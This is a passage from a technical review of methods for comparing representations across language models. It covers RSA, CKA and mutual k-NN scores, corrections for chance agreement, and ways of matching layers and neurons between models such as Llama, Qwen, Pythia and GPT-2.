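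The pooling method exaggerates this. Wu and Khosla average all of a text's token vectors into one, and at the first layer each vector still depends mostly on its own token, so reordering the tokens barely changes the average. Dropping tokens does change it, which may be why lists of content words, without words such as "the" and "of", agreed far less than scrambled sentences at the first layer under RSA. Using only the last token's vector would give a different kind of shallow agreement, with texts grouped by how they end, as happened with Wolfram and Schein's random strings.

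Gabriel and colleagues also don't count their embedding scores as evidence of shared processing, because any two models will place texts with the same words close together. The scores were 0.90 and 0.93, from two separately written sets of texts.

The deeper layers agree on more specific features of a sentence, but not on every aspect of its meaning. In another test, Wu and Khosla altered sentences while keeping most of the words. Swapping who advised whom in "The president advised the doctor" barely changed the agreement between models. Changes like turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" into "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. This effect was smallest at the first layer, grew through the middle and shrank again towards the output. Some of it could come from the difference in words between "nobody" and "a person", but an effect of wording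 alone should not grow with depth.

The trend again depends on the texts. Agreement was highest in the middle layers for sentences that people wrote for a brain-recording study. In the earliest layers, agreement was at least as high for lists of made-up words as for real sentences.

### Close neighbours and the overall layout

Two layers may both place recipes far from court rulings but differ in which recipes they place closest together. Wu and Khosla tested this with a version of RSA in which they ranked all the distances once in each model, then correlated the ranks using only pairs in which one text was among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models.

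On 10,000 web sentences, the correlation over all pairs was about 0.53. With 2,000 neighbours per sentence it fell to about 0.31, and with 50 neighbours to about 0.10. These figures come from the second-to-last layer, so they don't show whether the gap between global and local agreement grows with depth.

The correlation of 0.10 indicates a good deal of local agreement, because the way of choosing pairs pushes the correlation down. In two unrelated models, about half the chosen pairs would be close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. A rough calculation gives such a set a correlation of about −0.6 rather than zero.

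Wu and Khosla also tried a smoother version that avoids this problem. It weights each pair by the product of a factor from each model, so unrelated models would score zero. Local agreement was still well below global agreement. Some of that gap is expected because correlations tend to shrink when the data cover a narrow range, but the results suggest that models agree only loosely about how close nearby texts are.

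This is compatible with the argument by Gröger and colleagues that local agreement is the more robust kind, because Wu and Khosla's local score depends on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues compared language models given captions with image models given the matching pictures. As the language models improved, the two kinds of model increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Mutual k-NN counts only whether items are neighbours, so it is a less strict test of local agreement.

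### What unrelated layers would score

A score of 0.3 could be strong evidence of agreement or none, depending on what two unrelated layers would score on the same texts. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level can be far from zero and depends on model size.

The first bias comes from width. Take two layers with d₁ and d₂ coordinates, filled with independent random numbers of variance 1, and n texts. The covariance between any coordinate of one and any coordinate of the other should be zero, but a finite sample never gives exactly zero. Call the table of these covariances C. The expected sum of its squared entries is

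E‖C‖² = d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

CKA is built from this sum, so it has the same bias. Once CKA is divided by each layer's similarity to itself, its chance level grows roughly as d/n for layers of equal width d. For pure noise, the chance level is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, that is 0.67 for 2,048 texts and still 0.29 for 10,000. Mutual k-NN avoids the problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

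Real activations are spread unevenly over coordinates. If a few directions carry most of the variance, the effective number of directions is much smaller than d, and so is the chance level. This effective number varies between layers, even though a model's width is usually the same throughout. In the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two directions held 98% or more of the variance in the middle layers. Raw CKA could therefore change with depth partly because its chance level changes. Murphy and Brostow use a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out each text's similarity to itself and has a chance level of zero.

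The second bias comes from searching. Many studies score every layer of one model against every layer of the other and report the best score. With M pairs of layers, chance average μ and chance spread σ, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected best score for unrelated models is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. A deeper model offers more pairs and so more chances of a high score. The bound grows slowly, however. The square root is 2.4 for models with 16 and 18 layers and 3.0 for two models with 80 layers each. Neighbouring layers are also so similar that they don't amount to separate tries.

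For mutual k-NN with ten neighbours among 2,048 texts, chance scores have a spread of about 0.0005, so picking the best of 1,344 layer pairs should raise the chance level by only about 0.002. For raw CKA with few texts, the chance level is already high, and picking the best pair raises it further.

### Correcting for chance, and what remains

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with one procedure, which works for any score:

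1. Shuffle the texts of one model, so that each text in model A now has a random partner in model B. Use the same shuffle for all of B's layers.
2. Recompute whatever the study reports, whether a single score or the best score in the whole matrix.
3. Repeat this, for example 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Replace the real score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by zero if s is below τ.

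The correction leaves a perfect score at 1. It lowers a raw score of 0.70 to 0.67 if the threshold is 0.10, and to 0.09 if the threshold is 0.67. Step 2 is essential when a study reports a maximum, because in simulations with random activations, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still produced inflated scores.

Across 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual k-NN stayed near 0.85. The same arithmetic applies to pairs of language models, although these results don't measure how strongly two language models agree.

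Shuffling tests only whether the two layers have anything in common. Two layers that encoded only the length of each text, or only which rare words it contains, would pass easily. The correction removes agreement that arises without any shared input, but leaves all the agreement that comes from both models processing the same words.

Gabriel and colleagues found this kind of shallow agreement when they sorted their texts into eight categories, such as questions and factual statements. The models agreed at 0.81 on which categories were similar, but they also agreed at 0.63 on average when the same texts were grouped at random, because word length and word rarity affected all the models alike. The categories added little, so the researchers dropped that result and compared individual texts instead.

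The procedure also assumes that the texts are interchangeable. If a sample contains several passages from each of a hundred documents, shuffling the passages freely breaks up the documents and sets the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues note that such data need a shuffle that keeps the groups together.

A significant result also doesn't show which layers correspond. An early layer of one model and a late layer of another can both reflect the topic of a text, and their score will then be well above chance. With enough texts, nearly every pair of layers may have a significant score. Gabriel and colleagues found significant agreement at every depth they tested, although its strength ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9. To show correspondence, a matched pair has to score higher than mismatched pairs as well as higher than shuffled texts.

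### Why some comparisons find weak agreement

A small independent experiment on six Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with 1 to 3 billion parameters found much less agreement than Murphy and Brostow did. On 10,000 varied passages, debiased CKA between models from different families peaked at about 0.2 and averaged 0.05 to 0.11 over 81 pairs of layers. These scores were low but clearly above chance. Between two Llama models, the peak was 0.91 and the average was 0.61.

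Murphy and Brostow also used debiased CKA, on several of the same model families, and report 0.76 for late-layer activations. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, since agreement on their word directions mostly levelled off above a billion parameters, but three other differences between the studies could explain it.

Murphy and Brostow average each word's activation over many snippets that end in that word. This removes most of what is peculiar to one context and leaves the word's general meaning. Without averaging, an activation from a single passage also reflects its position, its format and the model's prediction of what comes next. The type of text matters even when everything else is fixed. Klabunde and colleagues scored the same eleven language models on commonsense questions and on coding prompts, and the two sets of pairwise scores had an average correlation of only 0.34.

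CKA gives disproportionate weight to outlier coordinates, which vary far more than the rest. A coordinate with ten times the usual standard deviation has a hundred times the variance, and it counts ten thousand times as much as an ordinary coordinate in a layer's similarity to itself. In a layer with 2,048 coordinates, that one could outweigh all the others together. If the outliers of two models respond to different things, CKA will be low even where the other coordinates agree. It will also be high when the outliers respond to the same trivial thing, even where the other coordinates differ. Klabunde and colleagues warn of this second case for scores based on cosines.

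Murphy and Brostow found outliers in the late activations of 7 out of 17 models. When they clipped extreme values, the CKA between activations rose from 0.76 to 0.88, so extreme values had obscured agreement in their data. The low scores in the smaller experiment may have a similar cause, but nobody has rerun it with clipping.

Two Llama 3 models tokenize text the same way, which helps explain why their first layers scored 0.91 before either had done much processing. Models from different families may split the last word differently, so the final token is a whole word in one and a fragment in the other. Murphy and Brostow avoid this by using only words that are a single token in all five families. This makes the comparison of concepts cleaner but excludes many of the cases in which early layers would differ most. Averaging over tokens reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

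Gabriel and colleagues rejected layer-by-layer matching in the middle of the network because even the four transformers looked unlike one another in plots that reduced each layer to two dimensions. Such plots are weak evidence, because each model's two axes are the directions in which its own activations vary most, and these may have little to do with the content of the text.

One reason for suspicion is that in many transformers, attention settles by default on one token, usually the first, and that token's vector grows very large. Gabriel and colleagues saw signs of this in three of their four transformers, where the first token always had the largest vector. They averaged over tokens to avoid reading that vector alone, but the average still includes it. The vector has a weight of one eighth in the average for an 8-token text and one sixteenth for a 16-token text. If it is large enough,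 the averages for two texts differ mainly because of the texts' lengths.

That would explain why two directions accounted for nearly all the variance in the transformers' middle layers, and why Mamba, which has no attention, showed no such plateau. It might also explain part of the dip in agreement at those depths. Text length had little relation to the distances between texts, but that check appears to cover only the last layer, where the plateau had ended. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show whether that token is responsible for these effects.

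Gabriel and colleagues' fitted maps suggest that the middle layers have more in common than the plots imply. The researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on 128 texts, then used it to pick out the matching text among 32 new ones. At relative depths from 25% to 75%, the maps identified the right text in 56% to 67% of cases, against 3% by chance. Maps restricted to a rotation of the main directions did so in only 26% to 40%. The middle layers seem to share a good deal of information, but weight it differently enough that distance-based scores are low.

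Pairing layers only at equal relative depth may further deepen the dip in agreement. Telling whether the layers agree weakly or were paired wrongly requires searching across all the layers and repeating the same search on shuffled texts.

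## Matching layers one at a time or all together

Comparing every pair of layers produces a table of scores, and turning that table into a list of matches requires a rule. The usual rule, greedy matching, pairs each layer of model A with the best-scoring layer of model B, regardless of how A's other layers are matched. The list as a whole may therefore make no sense, even when each match looks reasonable by itself.

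### Hubs, gaps and two different answers

Suppose model A has two layers and model B has four. The table below gives a difference score for each pairing of a layer in A with a layer in B, where a lower score means a better match.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Greedy matching gives different results from the same eight numbers, depending on which model it starts from. Starting from A, it pairs both A1 and A2 with B3, which makes B3 a hub layer and leaves B1, B2 and B4 without partners. A therefore seems to use two layers for what B does in one. Starting from B, it pairs B1 and B2 with A1, and B3 and B4 with A2, so each layer of A seems to cover two layers of B.

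The problem is that A1 fits B3 only slightly better than it fits B1 (0.25 against 0.30), and a small measurement error could produce that difference. B3 also fits A2 better than it fits A1, but greedy matching from A's side never makes that comparison.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe a related problem with matching single neurons. In their example, two small networks have nothing in common, but every neuron in either one has a perfect match in a third, larger network. Greedy matching gives the small networks a similarity of 0 with each other and 1 with the large one. By the same logic, a deep model with many varied layers can appear to match almost any other model well. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the apparent match further.

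Forbidding shared partners has a drawback too, because it can force poor matches. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared greedy with one-to-one matching for the units of two image networks. The two methods agreed on most units, especially those with strong matches. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. For example, if one network has six similar filters and the other has five, the sixth filter ends up with an almost unrelated partner.

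Agreement between methods is therefore a useful sign that a match is reliable. In the table above, A2 and B3 are each other's best match, so they are paired whether we match from A to B or from B to A. A1 is paired with B3 only when we match from A to B, because B3's best match is A2.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport matches two whole collections at the lowest total cost. Khosla and Williams explain it with warehouses, some of which send goods while others receive them, with a price per unit on each route. The task is to find the cheapest plan that ships all of every sender's stock and gives every receiver exactly its quota. A sender may split its stock among several receivers.

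To match layers, give each of A's L layers a weight of 1/L and each of B's M layers a quota of 1/M. A transport plan P says how much of layer ℓ's weight goes to layer m. With C(ℓ, m) as the cost of that pair, the best plan minimises

Σ P(ℓ, m) · C(ℓ, m),

where every row of P must sum to 1/L, every column must sum to 1/M, and no entry may be negative.

In the example, each layer of A sends out half of the total weight and each layer of B receives a quarter, so B3 can't be a hub. The best plan matches B1 and B2 to A1, and B3 and B4 to A2, with an average mismatch of (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.30)/4, or about 0.29. The next best plan swaps B2 and B3 and averages about 0.34. Greedy matching from A's side averages only 0.225 because it ignores the quotas.

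Here the optimal plan gives the same matches as greedy matching from B's side. Unlike greedy matching, it doesn't depend on which model comes first. If both models have the same number of layers, the optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, apart from ties.

### Multi-Level Optimal Transport

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, apply this idea twice, first to the coordinates inside each pair of layers and then to the layers themselves. They compared Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 3B, using 2,552 prompts from a sentence-similarity benchmark and averaging each prompt's token vectors. The procedure goes like this:

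1. Take one layer from each model. For every coordinate of one and every coordinate of the other, compute the correlation across prompts. The cost of pairing the two coordinates is 1 minus that correlation.
2. Find the cheapest transport plan between the coordinates, with equal weights on each side. Layers of different widths cause no difficulty, because a coordinate can split its weight.
3. Record the plan's total cost as the cost of this pair of layers. Repeat for all pairs to fill the layer-by-layer cost table.
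4. Find the cheapest transport plan between the layers, again with equal weights.
5. Rebuild each layer of the first model from the second. If a layer's weight is split equally between layers 13 and 14, its reconstruction is the average of those two layers, each rearranged by its own coordinate plan.
6. On the 20% of prompts held back from the fitting, correlate each original coordinate with its reconstruction and average the results.

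The last number is the reconstruction score. The procedure does not use the order of the layers, so any diagonal in the layer plan must come from the costs. The method takes a lot of computation. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 3B has 36, so comparing them requires solving 1,008 separate transport problems, each between thousands of coordinates.

### Six pairs of language models

Shah and Khosla measure how close a plan lies to the diagonal. They place the first layer of each model at 0 and the last at 1, with the others spaced evenly between them. The diagonal score is 1 minus the average, weighted by the plan, of the distance between matched positions.

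| Models | Layers | Joint matching | Greedy matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | 16 and 28 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 2.5 3B | 24 and 36 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B | 24 and 16 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B | 24 and 28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 and 36 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B | 28 and 36 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

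These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a plan with no order would score. If matches scatter evenly over the whole table, the two positions in a match behave like independent random points between 0 and 1. The average distance between two such points is 1/3, so the score is about 0.67. For two models of n layers, the average distance is slightly larger, (n + 1)/(3n), which gives a score of 0.65 at 16 layers.

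If every layer matches a single hub layer at position h, the average distance is (h² + (1 − h)²)/2. A hub at either end therefore scores 0.5, and a hub in the middle scores 0.75, which is higher than evenly scattered matches would score.

Four of the six greedy scores lie between 0.59 and 0.67, no better than scattered matches would score. A single hub a tenth of the way from either end would give a score of 0.59, but other arrangements could too. The other two greedy scores are higher. Shah and Khosla write that greedy matching lacks structured correspondences, but that is too strong for the two Llama models, where greedy matching scored 0.93.

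All six joint scores are clearly above scatter, which equal weights alone don't guarantee. A plan that matched the layers in reverse order would meet the same quotas and score 0.5. So joint matching found order between Llama and Qwen, a family that Wolfram and Schein did not test.

It is less clear how fine that order is. Suppose the layers in each half of one model match layers spread evenly across the same half of the other. The average distance is then 1/6 and the score is 0.83. With thirds instead of halves, the score is 0.89. A strictly proportional plan would score 0.98 or slightly more. Coarse blocks could therefore produce the four cross-family scores, which range from 0.83 to 0.86, while the two Llama models come close to a fine-grained match.

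### Why reconstruction barely depends on the layers

Shah and Khosla also argue that joint matching reconstructs activations better than greedy matching. Their comparisons include two useful controls. One shuffles the rows of the layer plan, so that each layer receives some other layer's mixture of partners, but keeps the coordinate plans fitted to each pair of layers. The other keeps only the partner with the most weight for each layer in the joint plan.

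| Models | Joint | Joint, shuffled layers | Joint, heaviest partner only | Greedy | Greedy, fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 | 0.737 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 | 0.694 |
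| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 | 0.784 |

Joint matching beats greedy matching in every row, but it beats its own shuffled version, which assigns layers at random, by only 0.009 to 0.048. The shuffled version also beats greedy matching in four of the six pairs, so joint matching's gain over greedy matching probably doesn't come from finding the right layers.

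Much of joint matching's gain probably comes from averaging. The joint plan usually blends several layers, and blending noisy predictions cancels some of their errors. Suppose two layers each predict a coordinate with a correlation of 0.5, and their predictions correlate with each other at 0.8. The average of the two predictions then correlates with the coordinate at 0.5/√0.9, or about 0.53. This gain of 0.03 is about as large as those in the table. The shuffled plan still blends layers, but not the correct ones. Keeping only each layer's most heavily weighted partner removes the blending, and joint matching then falls below greedy matching in all six pairs.

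The same test gives a different result for brain scans. Shah and Khosla matched regions of the visual cortex between people who had looked at the same photographs. Shuffling the regions cut the reconstruction score from 0.244 to 0.135 for one pair of people, with similar drops for the others. The method can therefore detect a wrong match when the things it compares are distinct enough. The difference between right and wrong layers was far smaller with these language models and prompts.

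One reason may be that averaged token vectors vary mainly along a few directions, as they did in the small transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied. If the main direction here varies with a simple property such as sentence length, most coordinates in most layers will rise and fall together. Nearly any layer of one model could then reconstruct nearly any layer of the other fairly well.

Matching coordinates is also an odd choice for the residual stream, because training leaves its axes largely arbitrary. Even flipping the sign of a coordinate turns a perfect match into the worst possible one. Shah and Khosla also have a version that searches for the best rotation, but it took too much computation to use in their main comparison of language models. They ran it on one pair, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B, to test how reconstruction changes as they drop coordinates from the larger model. It reconstructed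 well, scoring nearly 0.5 with only 10% of the coordinates, but that test doesn't show which layers matched.

In ten pairs of image models, allowing for rotation raised the diagonal score in three pairs, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. The largest increase was from 0.60 to 0.91. A change of axes can evidently obscure the order of layers, but allowing for rotation doesn't always make that order clearer.

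The greedy version with rotation scored exactly 0.50 in all ten pairs, as it would if every layer matched the same hub layer at one end of the network. Shah and Khosla compare layers in this version by squared error, which depends on the size of the activations as well as their content. Unless the activations were first put on a common scale, the hub may attract matches because of the size of its activations. Greedy matching would then look worse than it would under a measure that ignored size.

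### Equal weights fix the stretch in advance

The quotas that prevent hubs also restrict ordered matches. Suppose a plan keeps the layers in order, so that no layer of A sends weight to a layer of B below one that receives weight from a shallower layer of A. A's first layer must then fill B's layers from the bottom up, each to its quota, until the weight of A's first layer runs out. A's next layer continues from that point, and so on.

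If all layers within each model have equal weight, the first ℓ of A's L layers hold ℓ/L of the total weight, and an order-preserving plan sends that weight to the lowest ℓ/L of B. A layer a quarter of the way up A is therefore matched to a layer a quarter of the way up B. With equal weights, this proportional plan is the only order-preserving one, whatever the transport costs. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the general formula for ordered transport along a line, which depends only on how the weight is distributed on each side.

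An ordered plan matches each layer of the 16-layer Llama model to 1.75 layers of the 28-layer one. Layer 1 of the smaller model is matched to all of layer 1 and three quarters of layer 2 in the larger, and layer 8 to three quarters of layer 13 and all of layer 14. Such a plan therefore cannot produce the nearly one-to-one match of early layers that Wolfram and Schein describe for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B.

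The following costs show what happens when the true stretch is uneven.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A1 clearly corresponds to B1, B2 and B3, and A2 to B4. But with equal weights, A1 has only enough weight for two layers of B, so one of its three has to be matched to A2 at a cost of 0.8. The three possible plans have the same average cost, 0.275, but their diagonal scores are 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50. The result can therefore range from a clean match to no match, even though the layers are in perfect order.

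A low diagonal score can thus mean that matching layers come in the same order in both models but at different relative depths. The scores of 0.83 to 0.86 between Llama and Qwen might reflect a loosely shared order, differences in relative depth, or both. A plan that lies on the diagonal is evidence that the models share an order, but not that matching layers have the same relative depth, since the quotas permit no other ordered result.

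Equal weights do no harm when two sequences progress at the same rate. Shah and Khosla added a third level to their method to match two training runs of Pythia 14M, a very small model saved at the same 154 points in each run. Joint matching paired early points with early ones and late points with late ones, while greedy matching showed no clear pattern. It was reasonable to expect proportional matching here because both runs followed the same schedule. It can't be assumed for two models of different depth and from different developers, because whether their layers match proportionally is the question being studied.

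*Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equal-weight scheme to copy parts of a large language model's weights into a smaller model of different design. It adds a smoothing term that rewards spreading the weight, so every layer of the small model receives something from every layer of the large one. In the second example above, light smoothing would give A2 a third of each of B1, B2 and B3. The transfer improved the smaller models on Malaysian, Cantonese and Thai tasks. These gains are encouraging for the transfer, but they don't confirm the layer plan in detail, because a blend of roughly suitable layers might help even if some of the matches were wrong.

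### Is greediness at fault, or the measure?

Shah and Khosla attribute the missing layer order to greedy matching. In support, they repeated greedy matching with RSA and with linear predictivity. They found no order with either, even though linear predictivity's fitted maps reconstructed activations far better than joint matching did, with scores of 0.69 to 0.85 against 0.38 to 0.56.

But Wolfram and Schein also matched greedily, and with mutual k-NN their best matches stayed near proportional depth, so greedy matching alone can't be enough to destroy the pattern. It finds the right layer when that layer stands out clearly, but goes wrong when the scores along a row are nearly equal, because small errors then decide which layer scores highest.

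Linear predictivity is likely to give such flat rows. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so a fitted map can often recover it from many different depths. The sample may also be too small. Fitting on 80% of the prompts uses about 2,040 texts, and three of the four models have at least 2,048 coordinates. If Shah and Khosla chose the best layer by an unregularized fit to those texts, the proof by Kornblith and colleagues implies that the choice would be close to arbitrary.

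The two studies also differ in that Wolfram and Schein used web texts and only the last token's vector, while Shah and Khosla used short benchmark sentences and averaged over tokens. Averaging includes the first token's unusually large vector, which could make the middle layers look more alike than they would at the last token.

A clean experiment would hold the texts fixed, compute one cost table per measure, and apply both matching methods to every table. Shah and Khosla's main comparison does this for one measure, and joint matching clearly helped there. They did not apply joint matching to the RSA or linear predictivity tables, and Wolfram and Schein did not apply it to the mutual k-NN tables. Most likely, the measure determines how much information about depth the table contains, and joint matching recovers some of that information when the table is noisy. Someone who needs a layer match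 today may gain more from changing the measure than from changing the matching method.

### Methods that let the stretch vary

Several other methods look at all the layers together without fixing proportional depth. The table shows how they handle the two examples above.

| Method | Imposes order? | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy from A | No | Both to B3 | A1 to B1, B2 or B3; A2 to B4 |
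| Greedy from B | No | A1 to B1–B2; A2 to B3–B4 | A1 to B1–B3; A2 to B4 |
| Equal-weight transport | No | A1 to B1–B2; A2 to B3–B4 | A1 to two of B1–B3; A2 to the third and B4 |
| One-to-one assignment | No | A1 to B1; A2 to B3 | A1 to B1, B2 or B3; A2 to B4 |
| Dynamic time warping | Yes | A1 to B1–B2; A2 to B3–B4 | A1 to B1–B3; A2 to B4 |

One-to-one assignment gives each layer of the shallower model its own partner and leaves the deeper model's remaining layers unmatched. This prevents hubs without forcing the matches to follow layer order or proportional depth, so matches that came out in order would be evidence that the layers correspond in order. The main drawback is that it doesn't show where the unmatched layers belong. The choice among neighbouring layers will also be unstable when their scores are close.

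Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, add the requirement that partners ascend. They also fix the first layer to match the first and the last to match the last. To find the best match they fill in a table, where S(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i layers of the shallow network within the first j layers of the deep one:

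S(i, j) = min { S(i, j − 1), S(i − 1, j − 1) + C(j, i) }.

The first option skips layer j of the deep network, and the second pairs it with layer i of the shallow one. Matching 32 layers to 80 takes at most 2,560 such steps, even though the number of possible ascending matches is enormous. Nguyen and colleagues built the method for combining image networks and measured the mismatch between layers as 1 minus CKA. For language models, a measure that better distinguishes layers at different depths would probably work better.

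Another option is to loosen the quotas. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (Séjourné, Peyré and Vialard, 2022) reviews methods that let the total weight differ between the two sides, which makes the match more robust to outliers and missing data. A layer with no real counterpart would be an outlier in this sense. A simple variant keeps B's quotas but lets A's layers carry more or less than their share, with a penalty of λ per unit of deviation.

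In the second example, moving the misplaced quarter from A2 to A1 reduces the total mismatch by 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175, but adds a penalty of 0.5λ because it leaves each of A's layers a quarter away from its share. The method therefore makes the move and finds the uneven stretch whenever λ is below 0.35. The first example comes out the same at any λ, because each of B's layers already has its better-matching partner.

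This variant has greedy and joint matching as its two extremes. When λ is very large, it is equal-weight transport, and when λ is zero, it is greedy matching from B's side, including the hubs. The user has to pick a value in between, and the stretch in the resulting match depends partly on that choice. One could choose λ by testing how well the match works on new texts, but the small differences in Shah and Khosla's reconstruction scores suggest that the test would need a more sensitive criterion.

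Dynamic time warping, which comes from speech recognition, handles stretch most directly. Two people may say the same word at different speeds, and the method lines up their sounds by stretching one recording locally. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reconstructing impaired speech, defines the method as finding the path with the lowest total through the cost table, moving only forward from the first pair to the last. For layers, the path starts at the pair of first layers and ends at the pair of last layers. Where it runs horizontally, one layer of A matches several layers of B.

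The path in dynamic time warping always moves forward, so the method gives an ordered match even for two unrelated models. It can measure how a shared order stretches, but it can't show that the order exists. One way to test for a shared order is to shuffle one model's layers many times and see whether the real order gives a path with a much lower total distance. *AP-GRPO* also notes that the single best path can be unstable when the distances are noisy. Neighbouring layers of a language model differ so little that many paths will have nearly the same total distance, so a band of near-best paths would show the uncertainty better than a single path.

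*Contravariance Theory* (2026) takes a looser approach that it calls depth warping. It compares each layer of one network with a window of layers in the other, because matching features often seem to lie at nearby but not identical depths. The window can also match a feature in one network to parts spread over several layers of the other. Researchers still have to choose where to place each window, so the method is better suited to refining a rough match than to finding one.

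Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, applied dynamic time warping to 43 language models from ten families, with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters. For each layer, they first measured how strongly 12 linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause and the frequency of particular words, determine which sentences lie far apart. These measurements form the layer's profile, and the warping compares two models' sequences of profiles. Models of the same family were close together even when their depths differed a lot, but release date predicted the distances between models even better than family did.

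Jalouzot and colleagues use the warping to get a single distance for each pair of models, but do not list which layers it matched. Their profiles still help explain why greedy matching can pair the wrong layers. In many families, the last layers had profiles close to those of the first, perhaps because both represent something close to individual words. A greedy search could then match an early layer with a late one, a jump that warping does not allow.

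The linguistic features explained distances best in the middle layers, where the correlation was 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.2 near both ends. Within a family, the peak was at a similar relative depth in small and large models, but its position differed between families. Layer 14 of Pythia 6.9B had much the same profile as layer 21 of Mamba 790M, with relative-clause type the most important feature in both. That feature mattered little in layer 16 of Qwen 3 4B, although all three layers are about 44% of the way through their models. For this kind of information, matching layers by relative depth seems to work better within a family than between Pythia and Qwen.

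## Matching single neurons and learned features across models

Two layers that share information can still get a low geometric similarity score if they weight it differently. Matching their neurons or features one at a time avoids this problem. For example, if both layers have a signal for legal text but it is five times stronger in one, the two signals still match because correlation doesn't depend on a signal's overall strength.

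Matching individual neurons or features also gives more detail about depth than matching whole layers. It shows how many of layer 8's neurons or features have their match in each layer of the other model, rather than only which layer matches best overall.

### Neurons shared between training runs

Neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward network, are the obvious parts to match. They are not arbitrary in the way the axes of the residual stream largely are, because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change its output.

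Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. For each neuron in one copy, they correlated its activity with that of every neuron in the other copies over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest correlation for each copy. To get a baseline for the highest of so many correlations, they repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its highest correlation, averaged over the other four copies, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

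In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Each model was compared with copies that had the same design and training data. Such copies should be the easiest models to match, so neurons look like a poor unit for comparing models from different developers.

Still, the best partners tended to lie at similar depths, though Gurnee and colleagues measured this for all neurons, not just the universal ones. Some kinds of universal neuron were also concentrated in certain of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. Neurons for a particular word or word fragment were mostly in the first two layers, and neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in the fifth to seventh. Neurons that raise the scores of a related set of next tokens became common after the halfway point. Neurons for grammatical properties such as negation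 and plurals were not concentrated in any particular layers, so matching them across models gives little information about which depths correspond.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that universal neurons appear early in training and become more numerous, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, so the matches seem stable. But because the models all have the same number of layers, comparing them can't help us choose between relative depth and the other rules.

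### Sparse autoencoders

One reason neurons match badly is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

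x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fⱼ is that feature's activity on the current token. The autoencoder computes each fⱼ from x with a linear map and sets negative results to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most of the fⱼ are zero for any given token. The activation for "Tuesday" might become 4 parts "day of the week", 2 parts "start of a sentence" and 1 part "scheduling". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the penalty also favours weaker activity even when the same features are active. Many newer versions avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the most active features.

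Features are useful for comparing models because their activity doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate a layer's activations, we can rotate the dictionary with them and get the same values of fⱼ. Researchers can therefore run two models on the same text and correlate a feature's activity in one model with that of every feature in the other, without first fitting a map between the models. They then pair the feature with the one that has the highest correlation.

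### Where Pythia's features recur in Mamba

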